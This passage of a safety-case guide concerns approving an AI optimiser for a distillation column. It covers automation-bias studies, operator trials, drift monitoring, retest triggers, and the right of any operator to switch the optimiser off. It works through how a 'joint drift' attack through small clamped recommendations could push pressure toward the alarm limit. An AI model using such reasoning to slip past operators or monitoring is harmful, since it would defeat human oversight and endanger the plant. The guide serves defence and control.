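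An experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* supports the critic. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated, so the figures do not measure the effect of a real product. But many radiologists followed the wrong suggestion even though they had the mammogram in front of them, just as the operators will have the true pressure.

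Other experiments found much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and in both they were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists' performance generally improved with AI, and automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. The pathologists seemed reluctant to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment.

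An operator who rejects a good recommendation usually loses only the steam savings, because the column runs as it would have without the optimiser, but one who accepts a bad recommendation may raise the column's pressure. The owner should therefore make rejection easy, even if operators reject some good advice.

Because the clamp limits each change, a joint drift succeeds only if an operator accepts a series of small increases, so the 30% acceptance rate does not directly give its chance of success. Suppose the pressure reaches the alarm limit only if the operator accepts at least eight of 12 recommendations over two hours. If each decision is independent and has a 30% chance of acceptance, the attack succeeds about 1% of the time. But if 30% of operators accept everything and the rest accept nothing, it succeeds 30% of the time. The earlier trial tested single recommendations, so it cannot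 show which figure is closer to the truth.

The approval therefore takes effect only after a second trial on the training simulator, with the new display and complete drifts instead of single errors. Operators must keep the pressure below 1.8 bar in all 30 drifts, which are spread over all the shifts. If the runs are independent, 30 successes show with 95% confidence that operators fail less than 10% of the time, which matches HSE's typical figure. The plant has fewer than 30 operators, so the runs are not fully independent, and that doubt is recorded in the case.

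Testers can also use the trial to compare two displays. One shows the recommendation and the independent pressure together. On the other, operators enter their preferred setpoint before seeing the recommendation. The experiment with pathologists suggests that people who have already formed a view are harder to mislead. Entering a setpoint 72 times in a shift could be tiresome, though, so the plant might require it only when pressure is above 1.6 bar.

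If operators fail the trial with both displays, the critic is right about this column. The optimiser then stays in shadow mode until the ceiling is ready.

### Conditions for keeping the approval

Some doubts are about what will happen after approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls doubts about outside factors that affect safety "contextual" and suggests monitoring in operation as one way to manage them. For the column, these factors include deposits in the condenser, new feeds, changes at the supplier and operators' growing trust in the advice.

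To monitor for drift, plant software compares the independent pressure reading each day with the pressure the column simulator predicts for the actual steam flow. A growing difference may mean the condenser is losing capacity, even if the optimiser has not yet made a harmful recommendation. CISA and its partners suggest statistical process control, a standard method for spotting unusual values, in their example of monitoring an AI system.

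The limits for this comparison are a compromise between false alerts and slow detection. If daily errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, an alert at three standard deviations from the average gives about one false alert a year. But if deposits shift the average by one standard deviation, the first alert takes about 44 days. Also checking each week's average error, with a limit of three standard deviations of that weekly average, reduces the delay to about 19 days. The plant should use both checks, because the daily one is better at detecting a sudden change.

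Engineers also track how often operators accept recommendations. If the acceptance rate rises from 80% to 99%, the advice may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking it. Giving operators a few deliberately wrong recommendations on the training simulator every three months would help to distinguish the two.

Alsayed distinguishes monitoring, which means reporting how a system behaves, from assurance, which means deciding whether it may continue. Each limit therefore needs an action to take when it is crossed and a named person responsible for that action. In the invented plant, one weekly alert sends the optimiser back to shadow mode until the process engineer has found the cause.

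**Retest triggers.** Some changes make earlier evidence incomplete even if nothing appears to be wrong.

| Change | What the earlier tests no longer cover | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The new version's behaviour, even in familiar conditions | All behaviour tests, the 24 attack scenarios and a new search |
| New product or feed | Recommendations for mixtures outside the tested envelope | Simulator tests, then shadow mode with the new product |
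| New or relocated sensor | The effects of that sensor's faults and delays | Data-fault tests and every attack scenario that uses the sensor |
| New supplier, or new access for an existing one | Who can alter the model, its data or its updates | A revised threat model, a cybersecurity test of the new access and matching adversarial tests |
| Change to the clamp, checks or display | The protection outside the model, or how operators respond | Tests of the changed limit, or another operator trial |

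The optimiser runs only in shadow mode during a retest. The plant can act on a trigger only if it learns of the change, so the contract must require the supplier to announce updates in advance. CISA and its partners also want vendors to tell customers about any signs they find that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The plant should not rely on announcements alone, so its control code accepts recommendations for display only while the server runs the approved model file.

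In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that a finished assessment cannot bound what an attacker with continuing access does later. The owner therefore ends the supplier's permanent connection to the optimiser's server. The supplier can then connect only for scheduled work, while a plant engineer watches.

Any operator may switch the optimiser off at any time without first asking permission or giving a reason. The shift supervisor, the process engineer and the security lead can each keep it off. A single harmful recommendation suspends the approval, even if an operator rejected it, as does any sign of tampering with the server. Restoring the approval requires the same signatures as granting it.

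These powers are useful only if the plant can run comfortably without the optimiser. If production targets depend on the steam savings, a supervisor may hesitate to switch the optimiser off on a busy afternoon, when it is most likely to be wrong. The owner therefore sets targets that operators can meet under manual control, and continues to rehearse the switch to manual. The approval expires after 12 months unless the signatories renew it, because an unnoticed change will not trigger a retest.
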